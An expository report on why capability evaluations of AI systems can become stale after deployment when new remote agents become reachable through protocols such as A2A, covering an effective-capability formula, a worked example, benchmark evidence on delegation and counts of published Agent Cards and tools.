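# Keeping AI capability evaluations current as new outside agents become available after deployment

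## How an AI system can become more capable without being changed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do at its best. AI developers and government institutes run these tests before a system goes into use, often to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The developer then decides, partly based on the results, whether to release the system and with what safeguards. The results show what the system could do on the date of the test. Some AI systems can now search the internet for AI agents run by other organisations and give them part of a job. A system that failed at a task in January may therefore succeed in March if a better agent has come online, even though nobody has changed the system itself. Anyone relying on the January result needs a way to notice when this happens and test the system again.

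### Agents, scaffolds and thresholds

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action such as a web search or a computer command, receives the result, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time or money. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called a scaffold turns that text into actions, supplies the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and runs the loop. In the common ReAct scaffold, one model alternates between planning and acting. Other scaffolds divide the work, for instance among a planner that breaks up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces and a rater that reviews progress.

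The choice of scaffold can substantially affect a model's score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of the two levels in the study, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The comparison is also imperfect because the ReAct scaffold had a slightly different set of tools from the other two. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. Still, a score on such a test reflects both the model and the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly warns that safety tests of the bare model mischaracterise the safety of a model that people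 will deploy as an agent.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account by Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Evaluators' main difficulty is getting the system to try. A failed test may show only that they did this poorly, for example with a weak prompt or a clumsy scaffold. Elicitation is the effort they put into drawing out the system's best performance. Starace notes that because this effort has limits, METR, an independent evaluation group, treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds.

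A danger threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or holds back a release. For example, it might concern how much a model can help someone develop a biological weapon. Evaluators want their result to fall below the threshold by a safety margin, which allows for errors in the test and later gains in capability. They should worry most about underestimating a system's capability, because a system that scores too low is released with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

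### One delegation, step by step

A remote agent is an AI agent that another party runs and a system can ask to do work over a network. Delegation means handing part of a task to a remote agent and using what it returns. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the transfer of authority and responsibility and how the parties come to trust each other. The narrower sense is enough for measuring capability.

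The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies delegate tasks to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, and more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A related standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and databases.

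The client is the agent that requests a task, and the remote agent carries it out. The client first has to find the remote agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable description that the remote agent publishes, usually as a file with a standard name at a fixed location on its operator's web domain. A client can also get the card from an agent directory, a searchable list of remote agents and their claimed abilities, or its developer can enter the details in its settings by hand. A2A has no standard interface for directories (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*), so a client that can search one directory may not be able to search another. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, treats discovery as one more action in the agent's loop, which the agent can take before a task begins or when a need arises partway through. In the second case, the client may use an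 agent that its developer has never heard of.

Next the client reads the card, which contains the agent's name, description, version and addresses, the ways to log in, and a list of skills, each with a description and often a few example requests. The client uses the skills list to judge whether the agent suits the job. The agent's operator writes that list, and *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the examples as closer to product copy than to documentation. A digital signature can help a client check where a card came from, but it doesn't show that the agent performs well. In the benchmark *AgentSearchBench* (2026), search methods that mainly match a task to agents' descriptions often miss the best-performing agents, and even a small number of trial runs substantially improves the ranking.

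The client then logs in and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. In an example from the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, the client asks for an image of a sailboat on the ocean.

The remote agent may answer a small request immediately with a message. Otherwise it opens a task with an identifier that the client can use to follow the work. The task's ordinary states are "submitted" and "working", and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause if the remote agent needs login details or more information. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client asks for a flight booking without naming any cities, and the remote agent asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. While a task is open, the client can check its status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or provide an address where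 the remote agent can send them. The last option makes it practical to delegate long jobs, because the client doesn't have to stay connected.

The result comes back as an artifact, such as a document, a table of data or, in the sailboat example, an image file. To change the boat to red afterwards, the client has to open a new task that refers to the old one, because a finished task cannot restart. Once it has the artifact, the client continues its own work much as if it had made the artifact itself.

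The client receives a card, a task identifier, a series of states and an output, but never sees the remote agent's model, reasoning, memory or tools. The designers of A2A intended this, and the A2A Protocol specification includes "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Companies like the arrangement because they can cooperate without exposing how their agents work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that it also makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder.

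This opacity creates two problems for an evaluator. The card has a field for the agent's version but none for its underlying model, so an operator could switch to a stronger model without changing the card. The remote agent may also call other agents that the client cannot see, so what the client can achieve may depend partly on parties it has never dealt with.

### Effective capability

A model's score on its own says too little about a system that can delegate. Effective capability is what a model can achieve with a given scaffold, budget and environment:

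C(t) = f(M, S, B, E(t))

Here M is the model with its weights, S is the scaffold, and B is the budget of money, time and computation for the task. E(t) is the environment, meaning the remote agents, tools and services that the system can reach on date t, together with their prices and access conditions. C can be any score the evaluators choose, such as the share of attempts at a task that succeed. When a new remote agent appears in a directory that the system can search, E moves and M, S and B stay where they were. The gain from the newcomer is the difference between two values of the same function:

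gain = f(M, S, B, E(after)) − f(M, S, B, E(before))

E also changes when an existing remote agent cuts its price, starts accepting new customers, or gets a better model while its card stays the same, though these changes are harder to see than a new listing.

Here, f describes the best the system can do, which an extra agent cannot lower if the system is free to ignore it. Actual performance can still fall if the system gives the new agent a job that the system would have done better itself. A lower score after a new agent is listed therefore does not show that the agent is useless.

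A system can also become more capable after deployment if a developer gives it new weights, it accumulates memory from earlier work, or somebody installs new skills in it. These changes alter the system itself, so its operator can in principle find them by comparing it with the copy that evaluators tested. The operator can't detect a new remote agent this way, because its arrival changes nothing inside the system.

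Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues drew much of this distinction earlier, in different terms, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They call the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world its affordances. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it can get for itself. For example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition among its reachable capabilities, because it can go to an online calculator. Additional affordances enlarge a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. A remote agent can play the same role as the calculator, and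 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts permission to prompt other AI systems as an affordance.

The formula adds a budget and a date to this scheme. The date matters for policy. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. This works well when a developer decides to connect a model to the internet, but when a stranger lists a new agent, nobody responsible for the system has proposed anything. The developer made the relevant decision, to let the system look for agents at all, before the new agent existed.

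Claims about capability tend to omit the date. Harding and Sharadin distinguish generic capabilities, such as being able to hit a home run, from specific ones, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" is a generic claim. Omitting the date matters little for a model that works alone with fixed weights, but it matters for a system that can hire other agents, because what that system can do depends on which agents are available at the time.

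The same omission appears in other work on ageing evaluations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a test result will lose its validity if models go on learning from their users, whereas it considers an evaluation of today's frozen models valid until the developer's next update. This is a fair account of M, but it leaves out E. An evaluation is stale when its result no longer describes the system because conditions have changed since the test, and this can happen even when the weights are frozen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some problems with agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, which is another reason for caution about tests before release.

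### A worked example with three steps

An invented example shows how much a single newcomer can change, and on what the change depends. A task has three steps, and the system must get all of them right. Working alone, it completes the first step with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.2. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole task is

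0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, or about 16%.

Now somebody lists a remote agent that completes the third step with probability 0.8. The system finds this agent and uses it correctly nine times in ten, and otherwise does the step itself. The third step then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the whole task with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.599, or about 60%.

Suppose the developer had set a danger threshold of 50% for this task. In the evaluation before deployment, the system was 34 points below the threshold. It is now 10 points above it, with the same weights and scaffold.

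Suppose instead that the newcomer is a specialist in the first step and raises its success rate from 0.9 to 0.99. Judged by itself, this agent is more reliable than the other, yet the whole task now succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.178, about 18%. Because the probabilities multiply, the success rate of the whole task improves by the same factor as that of the step. In the earlier case, the third step went from 0.2 to 0.74, a factor of 3.7. The first step started at 0.9, so even perfection would improve it by a factor of only 1.11. A large gain requires a newcomer that greatly improves the limiting step, the one whose failures most reduce the success rate of the whole task, and the newcomer's general ability matters little.

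The nine-in-ten figure deserves as much attention as the new agent's own skill. Overall success is about 40% if the system finds and uses the agent correctly only half the time, and about 65% if it always does. Nine in ten may be too high for a real directory, given how often search by description misses the best agents in *AgentSearchBench*. A better search tool in the scaffold could also raise effective capability even if no new agent appeared, because the system would start using one that was already available.

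A larger budget can partly replace outside help. If the system could recognise a correct answer to the third step and pay for five independent attempts, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and the whole task would succeed about 54% of the time without a remote agent. Both assumptions are optimistic, since a model that fails a step once often fails it again for the same reason. But evaluators who allow only one attempt and later see the success rate jump when a remote agent becomes available should ask how much of that gain a larger budget would have produced without the agent.

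The steps of a real task are seldom this independent. A mistake in the first step may make the third one harder, and an otherwise good remote agent may do poor work when the request is muddled. Even so, the arithmetic gives evaluators a reason to record the success rate for each step as well as the total. A second system that completes each of the three steps with probability 0.545 also succeeds 16% of the time. If it gets the same remote agent for the third step, and finds and uses it equally well, its success rate rises to 23%, compared with 60% for the first system. The two systems had the same score before deployment, so evaluators would have needed the success rates for the separate steps to tell which one a new agent could raise above the threshold.

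## How much outside agents can add

For most tasks, a new outside agent probably adds little to a system that already has a leading model and good tools. When researchers give such a system helpers of about its own ability, its success rate often stays flat or falls. But a helper with expert knowledge, or with information the system cannot reach, can raise success on a particular task by 60 percentage points or more, which would use up almost any safety margin. Evaluators therefore need to know what their system lacks and whether an outside agent could supply it.

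### Four kinds of help

A remote agent can supply skill, access, parallel labour, or human and physical work. Skill means doing a step better than the client would with the same information and tools. Access means the agent's operator has something the client lacks, such as private data, login credentials or a licence for expensive software. Parallel labour means extra capacity, such as ten agents reading ten long documents at once. Human and physical work is possible when the operator employs people or runs equipment, and so can get a form signed or a sample tested.

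A stronger base model no longer needs a specialist agent for a step once it can do that step equally well. It also has less need for parallel labour, because a model that works faster and keeps track of more text can read ten documents itself, although a tight deadline may still favour splitting them among ten agents. However, better reasoning doesn't give a model a company's unpublished sales figures or the ability to do physical work. A more capable model may be better at getting access to data itself, for example by opening an account with a data provider, in which case it still needs the account but no longer needs the agent.

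One agent often supplies several kinds of help. A market-research agent, for example, may have both a database subscription and a good method for searching the database. If the client's developer later upgrades the model, the method may lose its value while the subscription remains just as useful.

Researchers were measuring such gains before agent directories existed. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other additions to finished models, and expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the additions were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those figures come from much weaker models than today's, and from additions that people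 chose to make to particular systems. Jones and colleagues (2024) reported that combined models can do things that none of them does alone.

### Expert instructions for a fixed model

The best recent evidence on skill comes from tests of agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts or reference material, that a scaffold loads when a task needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills curated by human experts. Each combination attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

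A few tasks improved far more than the average. The ten that benefited most gained a mean of 67 points, and the pass rate on one task, detecting computer network intrusions, rose from zero to 81.5%. Natural science gained 29 points and cybersecurity 19, while mathematics gained fewer than 10. The skills lowered performance on 13 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

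The models could not easily have written these instructions themselves. Li and colleagues had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting the tasks, and their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. This was partly because the agents failed to find the files they had written, or spent effort on writing that they needed for the task. With the experts' skills, the same three gained 18 to 25 points. Strong models benefited too. In one scaffold, GPT-5.5 passed 51.5% of attempts without skills and 67.3% with them.

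These gains are probably larger than a client would get from a typical search. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average. They also made suitable skills available to the agent, whereas a client using a directory has to find a suitable agent among many poor ones. A client can also read a skill file before relying on it, but sees only the output of a remote agent. However, the operator of a remote agent could combine the same expertise with a stronger model or private data, and so offer more than the file does.

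The supply of such expertise can also grow quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2.0 million by the end of April, although the later total may count some skills more than once. If specialists began publishing remote agents at a similar rate, an evaluator could not inspect each new one by hand.

### Access through another agent

Web search is the simplest kind of access. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can reach it only through another agent. They asked four models for facts such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Some of the facts were too recent to be in the models' training data. In two of the arrangements, the main model had no web search but could send questions to a copy of itself that did.

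On the newer facts, the models averaged 1% accuracy without search and 75% with direct search. They averaged 64% when they could choose whether to delegate to the helper and 66% when they had to. The helper therefore added more than 60 points for a system with no search of its own, but would have lowered the accuracy of a system that already had search. Over both old and new facts, delegation scored below direct search in 21 or 22 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, depending on whether the model had to delegate.

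The transcripts show several reasons for the loss. The main model sometimes added wrong details to a request, once asking about a film when the user had asked about a book. A helper that could not open a website did not always report the failure, so the main model sent it the same request again. The main model also sometimes rejected correct answers. When one helper gave the right year for a novel, 2016, the main model replaced it with 2022 from its own memory. The largest drop was in GPT-5's score on recent growth figures, which fell from 89% with direct search to 43% or less with delegation.

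The helpers in this experiment were free and honest copies of the client, so we can infer little from it about dealing with strangers. It does isolate the effect of access, because the helper was no more capable than the model that called it. Access to a licensed database or a set of credentials should help in the same way, and the gain could last longer because the client's developer cannot just switch that access on. But none of these studies tested paid or restricted access, or human or physical work. Evaluators have to estimate those gains from the task, by asking what a person with the missing data, account or laboratory could do that the system cannot.

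### More agents on the same job

Teams of agents allow a cleaner test of parallel labour. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of computation. In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work. In a decentralised team, the members debated with one another. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and discussion among the members.

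The table gives average success rates across the models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

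Teams improved results by a wide margin only in financial analysis, where different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time and a coordinator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, so there was little work to divide. The teams created unnecessary work, such as checking an inventory that every member could already see. Across all six benchmarks, using a team lowered performance by a relative 0.3% on average.

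Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for the software and command-line tasks, but the underlying effect loses statistical significance after a correction for the small number of benchmarks. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee a gain, as the command-line tasks show. An evaluator might still use the rule to decide where to look first. Tasks that the system usually fails and that divide easily into separate parts have the most room for improvement.

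The fixed amount of computation in Kim and colleagues' experiment is an important limitation for judging hired agents, because each team member received only a fraction of what the single agent did. A remote agent brings its own computation, and a client with enough money can buy more. The experiment therefore shows whether dividing a fixed amount of computation helps, but it may understate what a rich client could get done. It also understates the value of access, since no team member could reach anything that the single agent could not.

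The teams in the table used one model throughout. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web research, which is a little closer to hiring an outsider. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. In a related comparison, the helpers' ability mattered more than the coordinator's for all three developers' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong helpers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. A modest system that hires strong agents may therefore do better than one would predict from its own score.

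Very large teams use more computation per agent, so a client that can reach ten thousand remote agents gets less than ten thousand times the work of one. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents took about 7 turns per task and hybrid teams took 44. Teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and got worse with nine. In a separate test on application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the number of tokens (small units of text) used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose.

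Kim and colleagues' models are now old, but newer ones follow a similar pattern. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 166 workplace tasks, first alone and then with specialised sub-agents that the researchers had defined. With the sub-agents, the success rates of two of the open models, Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, each rose by 10.2 percentage points, while the two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded less often and cost more. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks for which the researchers had judged help unnecessary.

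Even the gains among open models overstate how much the sub-agents contributed. Ding and colleagues examined 625 cases in which the arrangement with sub-agents did better, either by succeeding where the lone agent failed or by succeeding more cheaply or in fewer steps. In 305 of them, the main agent did the whole job without calling a sub-agent. An evaluator who compares scores with and without a directory could also credit remote agents with gains they didn't produce, and should check the transcripts to see whether the system used a remote agent at all.

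### Choosing a partner from a list

A client that hires agents from a directory has to choose among them, but most team experiments don't require that choice. In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 11 models from seven developers could pass parts of a task to one another. The tasks came from GAIA and two other benchmarks, one of customer-service conversations and one of software function calls. In one condition, a model was given only the names of its possible partners. In three others, its instructions also contained a profile of each partner, and in the last condition it could look up a profile at any time.

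The profiles made almost no difference to the results. Over 23,375 task runs, average success stayed within 2.3 points of the names-only condition on every benchmark, with no statistically reliable effect. The models rarely delegated, less than once every two tasks on average, and they usually chose badly. With names alone, they picked the partner with the best record on the relevant skill 14% of the time. Letting them look up measured results when needed raised this to 30%, but putting profiles compiled from developers' claims and public rankings in their instructions lowered it to 7.5%. This last result is discouraging for Agent Cards, because operators write them themselves.

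Gao and colleagues also estimated an upper limit, in which each model hands the whole task to the partner with the best record on the main skill involved. Average success would rise from 41% to 68% on GAIA, from 70% to 85% on customer service and from 54% to 85% on function calls. Most of the potential gain is in weak models. MiniMax-M2.5 could go from 17% to 80% on GAIA, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93% and had almost nothing to gain. The estimates are optimistic by design, and they partly reflect weak models handing their work to strong ones. But this is a realistic danger for anyone evaluating a smaller system, because the new agent that matters most may be a frontier model offered for hire.

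In *DecisionBench*, as in a directory, the client chooses for itself from a list. But the list contains only 11 well-known models, whose names the client may recognise from its training, and no unknown operators with private data. The study also lacks a full set of runs in which delegation was impossible, so its comparison of ways to describe partners is more reliable than its estimate of the gain from having them.

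*AgentSearchBench* covers 9,759 agents from OpenAI's GPT store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the AgentAI platform, and uses 66,740 runs to test which agents could do which tasks. For concrete requests, about 38% of the agents at the top of the best search method's list were suitable. For goals stated in general terms, the best figure was 23%. The benchmark ranks agents that a client would really encounter against one another, but it doesn't measure how much better a client does after hiring one.

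### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what a whole network of agents might do, rather than how much one system gains from a few helpers. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Safety researchers have mostly expected AGI to arrive as a single system from a single developer. Under the paper's patchwork hypothesis, AGI may first appear in a group of agents that each fall well short of it. The agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill or tools.

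Their argument is mainly economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists where these are good enough. As specialists multiply and standards such as A2A make them easier to find and combine, the network will cover more kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a weaker form of the same thing, in which the network hires people for narrow or physical tasks while agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

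In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent coordinates the work. It asks a second to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth, which can run code, to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

A network like this could improve gradually as new agents join. Tomašev and colleagues describe how it could also improve suddenly, if somebody introduces a better orchestrator, software that divides up jobs and assigns the parts. The new orchestrator would match existing agents to tasks much more effectively. If a client's own developer installs the orchestrator, the scaffold S changes and the developer knows. If the orchestrator is itself a remote agent that accepts whole jobs, only the environment E changes. One new entry in a directory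 could then make many older entries useful, and a log that recorded only each newcomer's own skills would leave out most of the effect.

The upper limits in *DecisionBench*, which hold the models fixed and change only which of them does the work, suggest that such a jump could average 15 to 31 points. In *MS-Eval*, Ding and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a nearly ideal plan of what to delegate and when. It took somewhat fewer steps, but at about three times the cost, and its success rate hardly changed. The sub-agents could do little that the main agent couldn't, whereas the partners in *DecisionBench* included much stronger models. A better orchestrator can only draw on abilities already in the network, so a jump is most likely when a system has been failing to use available agents that have skills or access it lacks.

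### The case against a large gain

Coordination is the most obvious obstacle to a patchwork, and the experiments with teams support this. Unfamiliar agents add further difficulties, since the client may have to open an account, agree to terms and pay before it knows whether the agent is any good. Tomašev and colleagues accept this point, and expect the network to stay sparse while agents remain expensive to deploy and connect, but to grow very rapidly if standards bring that cost close to zero. They say they are describing a future network. Coordination problems are therefore a good reason to expect small gains now, but a poor basis for a forecast about an evaluation that has to last for a year.

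Unreliable partners are a second obstacle. If each of the four agents in the financial example does its part correctly nine times in ten, and one mistake ruins the report, the report will be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), unless the coordinator catches errors. Checking helped in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where a coordinator that reviewed its helpers' work cut the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information from between 16% and 25% to about 8%. No experiment here includes an operator who lies about an agent's abilities. Unreliability matters less when the client can tell a good result from a bad one. A client that can test code by running it can hire several poor agents and keep the one answer that works.

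The strongest objection today is that frontier models already outperform most of the agents they could hire. A leading model with ordinary tools can search for filings, extract the figures, run the analysis and write the report, so it can fill all four roles in the financial example. The closed models in *MS-Eval* did worse with helpers, and the strongest models in *DecisionBench* had little left to gain. Many of the agents in *AgentSearchBench* come from the GPT store, which lists customised versions of ChatGPT, and a client with a better model would have little reason to hire them for their reasoning. However, none of these studies compared a frontier model with the listed agents on the same jobs, so it remains an inference that frontier models outperform most of them.

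This objection applies to general skill and labour, but hardly to access or human work. *SkillsBench* suggests that specialised skill can also still help, since GPT-5.5 gained 16 to 20 points from the experts' instructions. A developer of a frontier system can reasonably give little weight to another general-purpose assistant in a directory, but an agent with access to a proprietary dataset, a specialist method or a laboratory deserves attention even if its underlying model is mediocre.

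*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that some organisations' agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. It lists several possible failures, including a population of agents acquiring collective abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. The study presents this as a risk to manage and doesn't establish how likely a patchwork is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, but experiments so far have found this only in limited settings.

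### One system, two dates

None of these experiments tests the same frozen system on two dates as the set of available agents changes, and no published study appears to have done so. The nearest substitute is to compare performance with and without help on a single date, as *SkillsBench* does. This measures the gain from the help the researchers supplied, but not how often a similarly useful new agent appears or how long a client takes to find it.

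*DecisionBench* shows why researchers avoid testing with a changing set of models. Gao and colleagues fixed their list of models, with prices and availability, as of 29 April 2026, so that every condition would face the same partners. They note that a different date would shift the scores. An evaluator of a deployed system, however, needs to see how the models, prices and availability change.

The other parts of the experiment are hard to keep constant. Kim and colleagues could not run Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn it in February 2026. Test tasks change as well. The current version of *SkillsBench* shares 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or environments. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) therefore warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. If a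 system scored ten points higher on the newer version, the rise could come from easier tasks, better help or both.

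## Recording which remote agents are available

To compare what a system can do on two dates, an evaluator needs to know which remote agents it could reach on each date. Nobody publishes a complete list of these agents. Available counts put the number of public agents in the hundreds or low thousands in the second half of 2026, compared with well over 100,000 tools, and many listings lead to no working agent. An evaluator can still build a useful inventory by searching as the system would, saving the results with their date, and testing the few agents that could add the most to the system's capabilities.

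### How a client finds an agent

A client that doesn't know which domains to check for Agent Cards can search a directory. The A2A Protocol documentation describes directories where operators register their cards and clients search for agents with a certain skill. A2A lets each directory define how registration and search work, so an evaluator may need separate software for each one. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) listed consolidating registry work on the project's roadmap. In September, Ghumare still listed the lack of a standard registry among the protocol's gaps.

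A2A also has no common vocabulary for skills. Operators choose their own names, tags and examples, so one may call a service "contract review" while another calls the same service "legal analysis". The number of agents an evaluator finds for a skill therefore depends partly on the search terms.

How complete an inventory can be depends on who controls the list. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes five situations. A developer may supply a fixed set of agents with its product, or an administrator may control the set on a company network. In both cases somebody has the full list. A client may also contact a partner whose domain it knows, or search directories shared by a group of organisations. Or it may search the whole internet, where any agent it finds can point it to others, so the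 set of reachable agents can grow during a single task and the evaluator can record only a sample.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard for this last kind of search. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, reported in June that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub had published a draft. Under ARD, a company puts a file describing its agents, tools and other services on its own domain. Search services collect these files from many publishers and use them to answer clients' queries, much as a web search engine does. One search service can also refer a client to another.

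The *ARD Specification* (version 0.91, August 2026, still a proposal) requires every search service to answer queries but makes listing all agents optional. An evaluator may therefore be unable to download a full list. In that case, the inventory would consist of a fixed set of queries and the ranked answers each returned on a given date.

ARD had very few users in its first months. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports that a July search of 37,751 reachable domains found only nine that published the file. Four of the nine files passed the project's own conformance tool. Only four search services existed, and they referred clients only to other indexes run by the same operator. ARD could matter much more if a popular assistant began using it by default, because every new publisher would then add to that assistant's environment.

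Several other discovery systems compete with ARD. An industry analyst in *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) calls the situation a "land grab", and the article points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services are easy to find. An evaluator who searches a different directory from the system's may find very different services.

### Counts of remote agents

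APIs.io is an online catalogue of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software use companies' services. In July 2026 it asked each of the 22,341 web hosts named in its catalogue for an Agent Card, at both the current standard address and an older one. Lane (2026) reports in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that 20,185 hosts answered and 65 providers had a card. Fifteen of those providers still used the older address, where an up-to-date client would not look.

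By 21 September, the APIs.io page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers, with 2,667 skills between them. This sixfold increase in under two months does not reliably measure growth in the number of agents, because the catalogue itself may have grown.

The conformance figures are harder to interpret. In July, 10 of the 65 providers passed every check of their card's structure. In September, 258 of the 421 did, while 124 failed a serious check. But the checks treat a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error and expect the older "additionalInterfaces". Version 1.0 of A2A requires the opposite, according to Ghumare and to Quarkus's release notes for a Java version of the A2A software. A card that follows version 1.0 can therefore fail, and one written for an earlier version can pass. The figures do show that formats vary widely, which can keep agents from being listed.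 According to *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), a single missing field excluded 53 cards from a registry. Rather than rely on anyone's grading, an evaluator can try each card with the client software that the system uses.

Even a scan of millions of domains can evidently miss a large share of the public agents. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains, about 1,600 times as many addresses as APIs.io tried in July, and collected 310 public Agent Cards. That is at least 111 fewer than the number of providers on the September list. One possible reason is that APIs.io also tries the separate hosts where companies keep their documentation and developer sites.

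Totals also depend on what counts as an agent. Onyx (2026), an anonymous index that combines six directories, had 2,441 entries on 12 July. Of these, 1,303 came from a census of services that charge per call, 677 from two directories of tools, and only 150 from the dedicated A2A directory. Having an Agent Card does not reliably show that a service is an agent either. Lane found that companies also use the cards to advertise tools, because the card is the best-known format for describing a service to an AI agent. For example, the card of Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish, leads to a tool server.

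The number of organisations supporting A2A is a different measure, and it grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation. Supporters include cloud companies and software developers that make A2A easier to use, and an organisation can back the standard without offering any agent to outsiders. Rijo gives a figure from November 2026 that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. This is weak evidence because it comes from a picture caption that doesn't list the firms or define use, but it is consistent with the small number of public cards.

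### Stein's study of 177,436 tools

The best evidence on growth is about tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers. One server might contain separate tools for reading, writing and deleting calendar entries.

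Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. He added servers from Smithery, a large MCP directory, and used two well-known lists to check that he had not missed prominent ones. This produced 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, projects without stars and servers without clearly described tools, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that the rest were real servers, which left 19,388.

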